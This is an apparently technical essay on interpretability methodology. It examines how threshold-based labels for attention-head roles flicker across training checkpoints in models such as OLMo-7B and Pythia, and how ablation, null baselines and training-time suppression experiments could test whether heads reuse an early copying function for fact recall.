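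Other methods are also sensitive to such choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the heads of the smallest GPT-2 on the greater-than task, altering the prompts either by replacing tokens or by adding random noise. The two versions picked out mostly different heads, and only heads 7.10 and 9.1 were among the main ones in both. *Gaze Heads* (2026) compared three scores for heads that attend to images in a vision-language model. Any two scores shared 26 to 43 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 9 expected by chance. This is an IoU of roughly 0.15 to 0.27, even though the model was the same and all three scores are supposed to identify heads that process images.

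Hakimi and colleagues used one method at every checkpoint, which prevents differences between methods from looking like changes in the model. They could also estimate how much their labels depend on the prompts, because they tried ten wordings for each relation before choosing one. If two good wordings gave sets of answer-specific heads with an IoU of 0.3 at the same checkpoint, an IoU of 0.2 across more than half of training would look much less dramatic.

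### Narrow roles depend on very few tokens

A general label depends on a head's average activity over every token of 160 sentences, whereas an answer-specific label can depend on a single token. The first should therefore flicker much less than the second. To illustrate this, suppose that every sentence has ten tokens, every answer has one, and every relation has 16 facts. Take a head that is in the circuit at a random 15% of positions. The typical random error in its score is

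√(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is 0.15 and n is the number of positions that the score covers. The last column of the table gives the real probability of keeping each label until the next checkpoint, from the Markov chain that Hakimi and colleagues fitted.

| Role | Positions behind one score | Random error (percentage points) | Probability of keeping the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,600 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
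| Relation-answer | 16 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Answer-specific | 1 | 36 | 0.48 |

The error is illustrative and probably too low for general heads, because the tokens of one sentence are not independent. But in the real data, labels were more stable when their scores averaged over more positions. We would expect averaging to produce the greater stability of general heads even if all heads were equally likely to change function.

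Even with averaging, random error can change the labels of heads very close to the cutoff of 0.1. A general head with a true score of 0.15 is more than five typical errors above the cutoff, so random error should almost never remove its label. A general head with a true score of 0.105 is within one typical error of the cutoff and could often lose its label.

Answer-specific heads have an additional problem, because a head gets the label if it passes the test for any one of 160 facts. For answers of up to nine tokens, being in the circuit for one of those tokens is enough. Suppose that a head has no function in fact recall but enters the circuit for each single-token answer with a small probability q, by chance. The probability that it enters at least one of the 160 circuits is

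1 − (1 − q)^160

If q is 1 in 400, this comes to about 0.33, so the head would count as answer-specific at about a third of the checkpoints even though it would be in almost none of the circuits at any of them. It would rarely get the relation-answer label instead, because even the smallest relation has 12 facts, and one active answer in 12 is below the threshold.

### What an IoU of 0.2 could mean

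The last example also shows how an IoU of 0.2 could arise without any lasting change. Imagine a pool of heads, each of which gets the label with probability p at every checkpoint, independently of the others and of its own past. A share p² of them has the label at both of two checkpoints, and a share 2p − p² has it at one or both. The expected IoU is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

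With p = 1/3, the IoU is 0.2. About 297 such heads would give 99 answer-specific heads per checkpoint on average, the number in the final model. None of the 297 would ever change, but two checkpoints would still have the same IoU as the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model of OLMo-7B. The IoU therefore can't rule out that the real heads behaved this way, though it doesn't show that they did.

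The answer-specific sets overlap much more than random sets would. Their IoU is 0.2, while two sets of 99 heads picked at random from 1,024 would share about 9.6 heads, for an IoU of about 0.05.

A fair comparison should also account for layers, because sets concentrated in the same layers will overlap more by chance. If the 99 heads in each set all came from the same 16 of the 32 layers, the chance IoU would be 0.11. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind for heads chosen by how much their attention varies. The sets from a quarter and halfway through training shared 30 or 31 heads, compared with an expected 12.6 to 13.4 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

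For general heads, the sizes of the sets affect the IoU more than chance does. The first checkpoint had 94 general heads and the final model had 233, so their IoU could not have exceeded 94/233, or 0.40, even if every early general head had kept its label. The reported value of about 0.3 is therefore fairly close to this maximum. The later rise to 0.8 is partly due to the group growing, rather than to heads keeping their roles more consistently.

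Some of the low overlap with the final model could still come from real changes near the end of training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed circuits in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through training and the final anneals, stages that use a different mixture of data. The model's IOI circuit scored 50–70% on a measure of how necessary it was before the anneals, and 9–13% afterwards. OLMo-7B also had a final stage with different data, so the components its answers depended on may have changed too.

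### Flicker produces large numbers of switches

The probabilities in the Markov chain come from counting labels at pairs of neighbouring checkpoints:

P(α → β) = N(α → β) / Σ N(α → γ)

Here N is the number of times a head had the first label at one checkpoint and the second at the next. The sum covers all five labels γ, including α. A single wrong label in the middle of a stable period therefore counts as two switches, one out of the true role and one back.

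A head that is always general but is mislabeled at random at one checkpoint in twenty would appear to leave the general role with probability 0.05, which is the rate in OLMo-7B. Some of the departures in OLMo-7B must be real, but the rate alone isn't evidence that any are.

The effect is larger for answer-specific heads. OLMo-7B's heads went from deactivated to answer-specific 763 times and back 588 times. If a head independently received one of these labels with probability p = 1/3 at each checkpoint and the other label otherwise, it would switch with probability 2p(1 − p) = 4/9 in each interval, or about 18 times over the 40 intervals. Just 66 such heads, about 6% of the model's heads, would account for 588 switches in each direction.

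Flickering can't as easily produce the difference between the two directions. A head that flickers between two roles can switch at most one more time in one direction than in the other, so the 175 extra moves from deactivated to answer-specific can't come from a small number of flickering heads. For the same reason, the net flows between roles in OLMo-7B are better evidence than the total numbers of switches, although changes in activity outside the answers can still affect the net flows.

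The Markov chain also assumes that a head's next label depends only on its current one, so it predicts the same future for a head that has been answer-specific at most checkpoints as for one that just received the label for the first time. We can roughly test this assumption on the last interval, from 838 billion tokens to the final model, which is about 90 times as long as usual by the study's step numbers (or nearly 60 times by the model card's token count). If we apply the published probabilities 60 or 90 times, an answer-specific head has only about a 5% chance of having that label at the end. So about 4 of the 72 heads that were answer-specific at 838 billion tokens should have had the label in the final model, but 28 did.

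The model of independent flicker doesn't fit exactly either. With p = 1/3, only a third of the heads would have the label again after a gap of any length, but 48% had it after one interval and 39% after the final gap. A mixture of stable and borderline heads seems more likely.

### Comparing scores with a null distribution

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tests whether the selectivity scores of induction heads in Pythia 1B could be due to chance. At each of five checkpoints, Xu built a null distribution by computing selectivity 500 times for a random position instead of the token that the head should copy.

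| Training step | 99th percentile of null scores | Highest null score | Highest real score | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of the null scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so researchers can use one threshold throughout training. If it had varied much more, a head could pass at one checkpoint and fail at another merely because the noise had changed. The highest null score ranged from 7 to 767, and at three of the five checkpoints it was higher than the score of any real induction head. Xu attributes these extremes to heads that concentrate their attention on one position, which occasionally happens to be the random target. A threshold based on the highest null score would therefore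 depend on a few chance matches.

The usual cutoff of 50 is at least 24 times the 99th percentile of scores from random targets, so it excludes nearly all scores that chance would produce. It also excludes most of the 33 heads that exceeded the 99th percentile at the end of training. Chance would explain only one or two of these 33, which suggests that many heads show some induction behaviour but score too low to count as part of the circuit. Some apparent recruitment and retirement may involve such heads crossing the cutoff.

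This calibration shows whether a head follows the induction pattern more than chance at one checkpoint, but not how much the same head's score fluctuates between checkpoints, which one needs to know to judge turnover. Estimating that fluctuation would require repeating the measurement at closely spaced checkpoints or in several training runs.

Ablations need their own baseline, because removing almost anything can harm a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts just 272 components in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After the anneals, removing a circuit made up of the top 30% of components cut accuracy on a multiple-choice task about colours from 93–98% to 28–30%. Removing an equally large random part of the network cut it to 38–63%. When only the top 10% was removed, the random control did just as much damage, so the smaller ablation gave no evidence that the circuit was special.

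Random controls can also vary, so a single control is not enough. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) used ten random seeds for each combination of four tasks and three models. The procedure for finding heads worked across the models, but it identified different circuits in each.

### Ghost heads

Even two causal measures can give different results for the same head at the same checkpoint. *Ghost Heads Across Training* followed OLMo-3-7B through pre-training, mid-training and a final stage of reinforcement learning called RL-Zero. It applied two versions of activation patching to mathematical tasks, from arithmetic to competition problems. The greedy version measures a head's effect on the model's most likely answer, while the distributional version measures its effect on the probabilities of all possible answers.

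The two measures agreed on most components. But some heads, which the study calls ghost heads, strongly helped restore the preferred answer while having almost no effect on the distribution. A near tie could produce this pattern. If a model gives "Toronto" a probability of 0.32 and "Ottawa" 0.31, a head that shifts 0.01 from "Toronto" to "Ottawa" makes "Ottawa" the preferred answer. The greedy measure would show a complete recovery, although the head had barely changed the probabilities.

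Choosing the most probable answer therefore applies another threshold, this time to the output. It matters most when a model is starting to learn a task, because the correct answer is then often close in probability to its competitors. During pre-training, OLMo-3-7B's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts levelled off long before the model could reliably solve it on the first attempt. In that period, a head's greedy score could rise or fall sharply because other components had slightly changed the relative probabilities of two answers.

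Ghost heads were most common when the training objective changed, then declined within each phase. Researchers would most want to look for changes in function at these transitions between phases, so a study that used only the greedy measure could mistake a temporary increase in ghost heads for heads taking on new functions.

During mid-training, the effects became concentrated in a few heads that both measures agreed on. RL-Zero did not bring the ghost heads back, so changing how a model trains does not always produce them. The same phenomenon appeared in three model families, but the tests used mathematics rather than fact recall. Information flow routes doesn't use patching, so this result does not show that any particular head in OLMo-7B was mislabeled.

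### Rules that reduce flicker

The simplest remedy is to keep the continuous score. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selects a head at the end of training and tracks that same head back through the Pythia checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head's attention to the second mention of a name was 0.009 at step 2,000, 0.849 at step 3,000, 0.692 at step 5,000 and 0.934 at the end of training. With a cutoff of 0.7, the head would appear to gain a role, lose it and gain it again. The continuous scores show a large early change followed by a smaller fluctuation.

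Following more than one score also helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the corresponding head's attention fell from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end, while a measure of its output became much stronger, from −0.246 to −2.105. Someone who labeled the head by attention alone could conclude that it was losing its role while its contribution was growing.

A study that needs labels can use two thresholds, a higher one for entering a role and a lower one for leaving it, so that a head keeps its label when its score falls between them. Alternatively, the study can require a head to pass the test at several checkpoints in a row. The table applies these rules to an invented head.

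| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| One threshold (0.10) | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Enter above 0.15, leave below 0.05 | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Above 0.10 three times in a row | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |

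With one threshold, the head switches roles five times. With either of the other rules, it switches once, which better describes a score that hovered around 0.1 and then rose.

Two thresholds would make little difference to the answer-specific role as Hakimi and colleagues define it. If an answer has one token, the head's score for that fact can only be 0 or 1, so it can't fall between the thresholds. But the underlying importance score is continuous, so one could apply the two thresholds to that score before deciding whether the head belongs to the circuit.

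Requiring a run of three checkpoints isn't very strict either. Over 40 checkpoints, a head that gets a label at random a third of the time would produce about one such run on average. If the rule required five in a row, only about one such head in ten would produce a run. But requiring a longer run would miss more short-lived functions. L4H6 in Pythia-160M behaved like a name-mover head for about 26 billion tokens, which is less than the 42 billion that three checkpoints span in the OLMo-7B study.

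## Which tests can show real reuse?

Suppose that an attention head copies repeated text early in training and helps to recall capital cities at the end. At least four explanations fit this history:

- Reuse: copying gave the head an advantage in acquiring recall, for example because it had already learned to find relevant earlier tokens.
- Recruitment regardless of copying: the head was suited to recall for other reasons, such as its depth or its initial weights.
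- Both functions all along: the head performs one operation that serves copying and recall, but the model couldn't recall capitals until its other components had stored them.
- Drift: the head's weights wandered away from copying, and its apparent function in recall is only noise.

The explanations predict different results in the tests described below.

| Explanation | Ablations over training | How often copying heads become recall heads, compared with other heads in the same layers | Suppressing copying early in training |
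|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Copying first, then recall | More often | The head acquires recall later, less well or not at all |
| Recruitment regardless | Copying first, then recall | Equally often, unless something else favours both functions | No effect |
| Both all along | Copying continues, and recall appears once the model has stored facts | More often | Recall suffers too, at least while the suppression lasts |
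| Drift | Copying fades, and the effect on recall is no larger than other heads' | Equally often | No effect |

A serious alternative to reuse is that training recruits a head regardless of its earlier function, because heads can differ in useful ways before training starts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to label a handwritten character by copying the label from a matching example. They repeated the training with each of the eight second-layer heads switched on alone, always starting from the same random weights. Every head could learn the task, but some took longer. The fastest was also the strongest when all eight trained together, so the initial weights may have been enough to determine which head copied best.

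*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) shows that, in a mathematical model of attention, heads can first come to differ in uninformative ways and only then specialise as the amount of training data grows. If language models behave similarly, a head's later function could depend on early differences that served no purpose.

### Ablating the head throughout training

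The weakest useful test is to ablate the head at every checkpoint and measure the effect on both copying and recall. The effects should be compared with those of other heads in the same layer. In the notation used earlier, where E_B(c, t) is the effect of ablating component c on recall at checkpoint t, the quantity of interest is

excess_B(c, t) = E_B(c, t) − average of E_B(r, t) over random heads r in the same layer

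The excess for copying is defined in the same way. This correction matters because ablation effects can grow just because components add more to the residual stream, as Tao and colleagues found for whole blocks. If a head's effect on recall rises from 1 to 6 percentage points and its neighbours' effects rise by the same amount, the increase is not specific to that head.

These measurements can count against drift, which predicts no lasting excess for recall, and can reveal a head that kept copying throughout. But ablating one head at a time can miss a function that several heads share. In the character-labelling model, removing any one second-layer head lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. Yet the model reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest of these heads active, and about 98% with only the other seven. A second test that switches off all the known recall heads except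 one therefore helps.

Ablation can also exaggerate how much a head contributes. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that an early behaviour can become vestigial, like the human tailbone. Removing the head may then damage the model because other components have adapted to its output, even though the model no longer benefits from the behaviour.

A head could also seem to have no function in recall if the only prompts were in a format unfamiliar to the model. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes Pythia 1.4B models that learned facts only from statements. When prompted with a list, the models produced just 4% of the facts for which they ranked the right answer first after a statement. The paper's patching experiments use states from other facts and random vectors of matching size as controls, which helps to separate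 the effect of specific information from that of any disturbance.

Even perfect ablations would leave reuse and recruitment indistinguishable, because both predict copying first and recall later.

### Comparing with the base rate

If having a general function such as copying helps a head acquire fact recall, heads that had one should become fact-recall heads more often than other heads in the same layers. In an invented example, a model has 20 fact-recall heads at the end of training, and 12 of them (60%) once had a general function. Among the other heads in the same layers, weighted to match the 20 heads' distribution over layers, 23% once had one.

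If the fact-recall heads were no different, we would expect 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 of them to have been general. The binomial probability of finding 12 or more is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.23ᵏ × 0.77²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004, summed from k = 12 to 20

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But this calculation assumes that the heads are independent, which they probably aren't, since heads in one layer share inputs and can take over each other's functions. The real probability would be higher. The researchers would also have to check both groups for earlier general functions at the same checkpoints, because noise is more likely to produce a general label when more checkpoints are examined.

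Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the general function helped. Some heads may start with weights that let them learn almost anything faster, so they would acquire a general function first and a specific one later. Matching heads by layer controls for depth but not for these differences in starting weights. A better comparison group would be heads from the same layers that had a different early function, such as attending to the previous token. If those heads became fact-recall heads just as often, being active early would matter more than having a general function.

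The published figures for OLMo-7B allow only a rough version of this test. By the estimate given earlier, about 19 of the 94 heads that were general at the first checkpoint had a different label in the final model. At most 20% of the early general heads therefore ended up in the relation-answer or answer-specific roles, compared with at least 17% of the other 930 heads. These percentages are close, but they depend on an approximate IoU of 0.3. If the IoU was 0.25, they could be 32% and 16%.

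Neither version matches the heads by layer, and the labelling rule can hide general heads that took on fact recall. The published totals therefore can't show whether OLMo-7B reused heads.

### Suppressing an early function

The most direct test of reuse is to change the earlier function while the model is training.

Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads learn to attend between grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. To discourage or encourage this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

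L = L_prediction + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the words in a pair. λ suppresses syntactic attention when positive and promotes it when negative. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Accuracy on a grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
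| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the model's grammar test score by 7 percentage points and prevented the sudden improvement that ordinary models show. This is strong evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but it doesn't show reuse, because the attention was still suppressed during the test. The model may need syntactic attention to use grammar, whether or not that attention helped it learn grammar.

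Ending the suppression before the test separates these possibilities, but the result depends on when it ends. Suppression for 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, although this advantage faded with longer training. With longer suppression, the model switched to an alternative strategy at around step 6,000 and then no longer developed syntactic attention in the usual way, even after the suppression ended. Results were worst when the suppression ended during this switch. A study that suppressed copying for only one length of time could therefore find help, harm or no effect, depending on the length chosen.

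The penalty itself can also harm the model. Promoting syntactic attention raised the loss by 0.62 without improving grammar, presumably because it forced the heads into attention patterns that were less useful for prediction. An experiment on reuse therefore needs a sham condition that applies an equally strong penalty to the same heads, but on an irrelevant attention pattern.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, extended the method to copying. They penalised two-layer GPT-2 models for attending in the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, which kept the models' induction scores close to zero. They wanted to explain why models' ability to predict how long people take to read each word peaks early in training, around when specialised heads form, and then declines.

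Ablating individual heads near the peak gave inconsistent results. Some heads' ablation effects correlated with their syntactic or induction scores, but no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Suppression during training had clearer effects. Models with suppressed syntactic attention generally predicted reading times better at the end of training, while suppressing copying gave mixed results. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the specialised heads matter mainly because they alter what the model learns afterwards. Apparently, a head's early function can influence later training even when removing the head at a checkpoint reveals little about its role.

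For fact recall, the number of heads in which researchers suppress copying also matters. If they suppress it in every head, recall might be delayed because the whole model lacks copying, which could slow many kinds of learning. If they suppress it only in chosen heads, other heads can take over copying. If the chosen heads then fail to acquire recall, their own lack of earlier copying is a more likely reason.

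### Supplying an early function

The opposite approach is to give the model a function from the start and see whether another develops sooner. Singh and colleagues did this in the character-labelling task by "clamping", or holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. Zucchet and colleagues intervened in a similar way with attention patches in their fact-learning experiment.

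When the researchers supplied only the attention pattern of one previous-token head, which induction heads depend on, the model's performance improved suddenly in much the same way as usual. When they supplied the first layer's full output, the sudden improvement took about 75,000 iterations rather than 200,000. Supplying this output also made it easier for the second layer to use, which may explain part of the speedup.

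Clamping different parts of the model in turn revealed three interacting operations: the first layer copies the previous token, and the second layer matches characters and copies the label. Each operation improved smoothly when the other two were already in place. When the model had to learn all three together, performance plateaued for a long time and then improved suddenly, because none of the operations was much use without the others.

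This is evidence that one operation's development speeds up another's, but not that a head's earlier function helps the same head acquire a new one. It also shows why checkpoint tests aren't enough. When the researchers corrected an operation at each checkpoint of an ordinary run instead of throughout training, the remaining operations seemed to develop suddenly too, even one that developed smoothly under clamping.

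Two details of the method matter for any test of reuse. When the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower because some of those heads normally have other useful functions. First-layer weights from a trained model also helped a new model much more if both models had started from the same random weights. The second layer has to learn where in the residual stream to find the first layer's output, and matching initial weights make this easier. A researcher who transplants a head could therefore mistake this compatibility for a benefit of the head's earlier function. Clamping activations instead of weights avoids this problem.

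An early function can also turn out to be unnecessary for a later one. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose training involves only 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When they trained it again with the other 16 held at zero, the induction head formed just as well and slightly sooner. If suppressing copying similarly left the development of recall unchanged, that would be good evidence against reuse.

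### A model that moved from copying to memory

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published case to reuse, in which a model first copies labels from its prompt and then relies on something like recall. The experiment used 12,800 kinds of character, each with a permanent label. Every training prompt showed two labelled characters and a third to be labelled, which matched one of the two. The model could copy the matching character's label, or it could memorise which label belongs to each character and pick that label from the two in the prompt.

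The researchers swapped the two labels in test prompts to tell these strategies apart. Early in training, models gave the label shown beside the matching character, so they were copying. Later in training, they gave the label they had memorised.

First-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own token, which looks like reassignment. Second-layer heads kept attending to the right label and copying it to the output. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as before, as long as the second layer had already formed in those checkpoints. Both strategies therefore used much the same second-layer operation, which is consistent with those heads serving both all along.

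To test whether this sharing affects learning, researchers trained a model on prompts that it could solve only by copying. It made little progress for a long time. A second model learned quickly because it started with fixed second-layer weights from a finished model that relied on memory. But the finished model had relied on copying earlier in training, which could have shaped those weights.

They therefore trained another model on prompts that it could solve only from memory, and took second-layer weights from different points in that run. Only weights from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences allowed a new model to learn copying. The researchers suggest that later weights failed because the heads had become too specialised, which means that shared weights can stop being useful as training continues.

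This is good causal evidence that heads formed under one strategy can help a model learn another. However, weights from the memory strategy helped with copying, whereas reuse in factual recall would require copying, the earlier function, to help the memory strategy. The model trained only on memory prompts learned its strategy without ever having copied, so copying was not necessary. The experiments don't show whether copying would have made the memory strategy develop faster.

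A simple mathematical model in the same paper shows how an early function could both help and hinder a later one. It learns four vectors by minimising

L = (‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the correct values. Copying and memory both need b and c, which stand for the shared second layer, but copying also needs a, while memory needs d. The constant μ makes memory the better strategy in the long run, and α penalises having both a and d. Because d is much larger than a, the model learns copying first, then switches to memory while a falls back to zero.

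Learning to copy can help memory in this model by improving b and c. But it also slows memory down, because the first bracket shrinks once the copying error is small, and d then improves more slowly. An early function could therefore have no overall effect on when recall develops, even if recall builds on parts of that function.

### Repeating the test over training runs

A result from one training run may depend on that run's random starting weights or data order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine more runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, this gives ten per size, all with the same checkpoint schedule.

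Head numbers don't correspond between runs, so the comparison has to use rates. For each run, a researcher would calculate how often early copying heads become fact-recall heads and subtract the rate for other heads in the same layers. If both kinds of head were equally likely to become fact-recall heads, the probability of a positive difference in all ten runs would be at most 1 in 1,024. Treating each run as one observation avoids assuming that heads within a run are independent.

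Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. Researchers should decide in advance whether to include them. If they are excluded, the probability that all eight remaining runs show a positive difference by chance is 1 in 256. The runs also agree only moderately on multiple-choice answers, so they may know different facts. Researchers should therefore limit the recall prompts to facts that every run has learned, or at least account for this difference when they analyze the results.

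Comparing more runs makes a correlation more reliable but doesn't establish its cause. A causal link can also exist without a correlation across runs. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammatical ability across ordinary runs, even though suppressing that attention damaged the model's grammatical ability. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to intervene in training to learn how circuit formation relates to other changes in the model.

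### A feasible experiment on fact recall

None of these studies tests whether a head's general function helps it to acquire fact recall in a language model. Their methods could be combined in an experiment on copying, using the 160-million-parameter Pythia design, which has 144 heads:

1. Calculate the difference in rates for the ten existing runs, which requires no training. If copying heads are no more likely than others to become fact-recall heads, a large advantage is already doubtful.
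2. Train a new model for 5,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens). From step 2,000, mix in biographies of invented people, so that the model can't learn the facts before copying has developed.
3. At step 1,500, choose the ten heads that copy most strongly, without looking at what they do later. Also choose ten heads from the same layers that barely copy.
4. Train again from the same initial weights and on the same data, but suppress copying in the ten copying heads until step 2,000.
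5. Train a sham version that penalises an irrelevant attention pattern in those ten heads instead.
6. Train a version that promotes copying in the ten heads that barely copied, to see whether copying makes them more likely to acquire recall.
7. Ablate every head at about 20 checkpoints in each run, on both copying and recall prompts, and repeat the whole experiment with ten random seeds.

A pilot run would have to show that the model learns most of the invented facts in the 3,000 steps available. The researchers would also have to confirm that the suppressed heads don't start copying again before they acquire recall. If the heads do, the penalty would have to last longer, and the researchers would have to test several end points to allow for the timing effects found in BERT.

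The design needs 40 training runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 10¹⁹ for each run. An Nvidia A100 GPU working at 40% of its peak speed would take about 22 hours per run, so all 40 runs would take about 900 GPU-hours. The actual time could be longer, because Aoyama and Wilcox needed about 70 hours on a single A6000 GPU for each of their two-layer models, which were also trained on 10 billion tokens. At that speed, 40 runs would take 2,800 GPU-hours. With 2,000 prompts of 30 tokens, the ablations would add less than 1% to the computation.

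A university group could afford this. One full training run of OLMo-7B takes more than 8,000 times as much computation as one of these runs. The result would therefore apply directly only to small models, copying, and facts that a model learns within a few thousand steps.

The main comparison is between the suppressed and sham runs. Suppose 40% of the chosen heads become fact-recall heads in the sham runs but only 20% do when copying is suppressed. With 100 heads in each condition, that difference would be about three times its typical random error if the heads were independent. If promoting copying in the other heads also made them more likely to acquire recall, the case for reuse would be strong. The model as a whole might still learn the facts on time, which would mean that copying influenced which heads took on recall but wasn't necessary for the model to develop it.

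If these heads acquired recall as often, as early and as strongly after suppression as in the sham runs, that would refute reuse for them. But with rates near 40%, ten seeds could rule out only a difference of more than about 14 percentage points, and halving that margin would take four times as many runs. If the suppressed heads acquired recall more often than the sham heads, copying would have hindered them.
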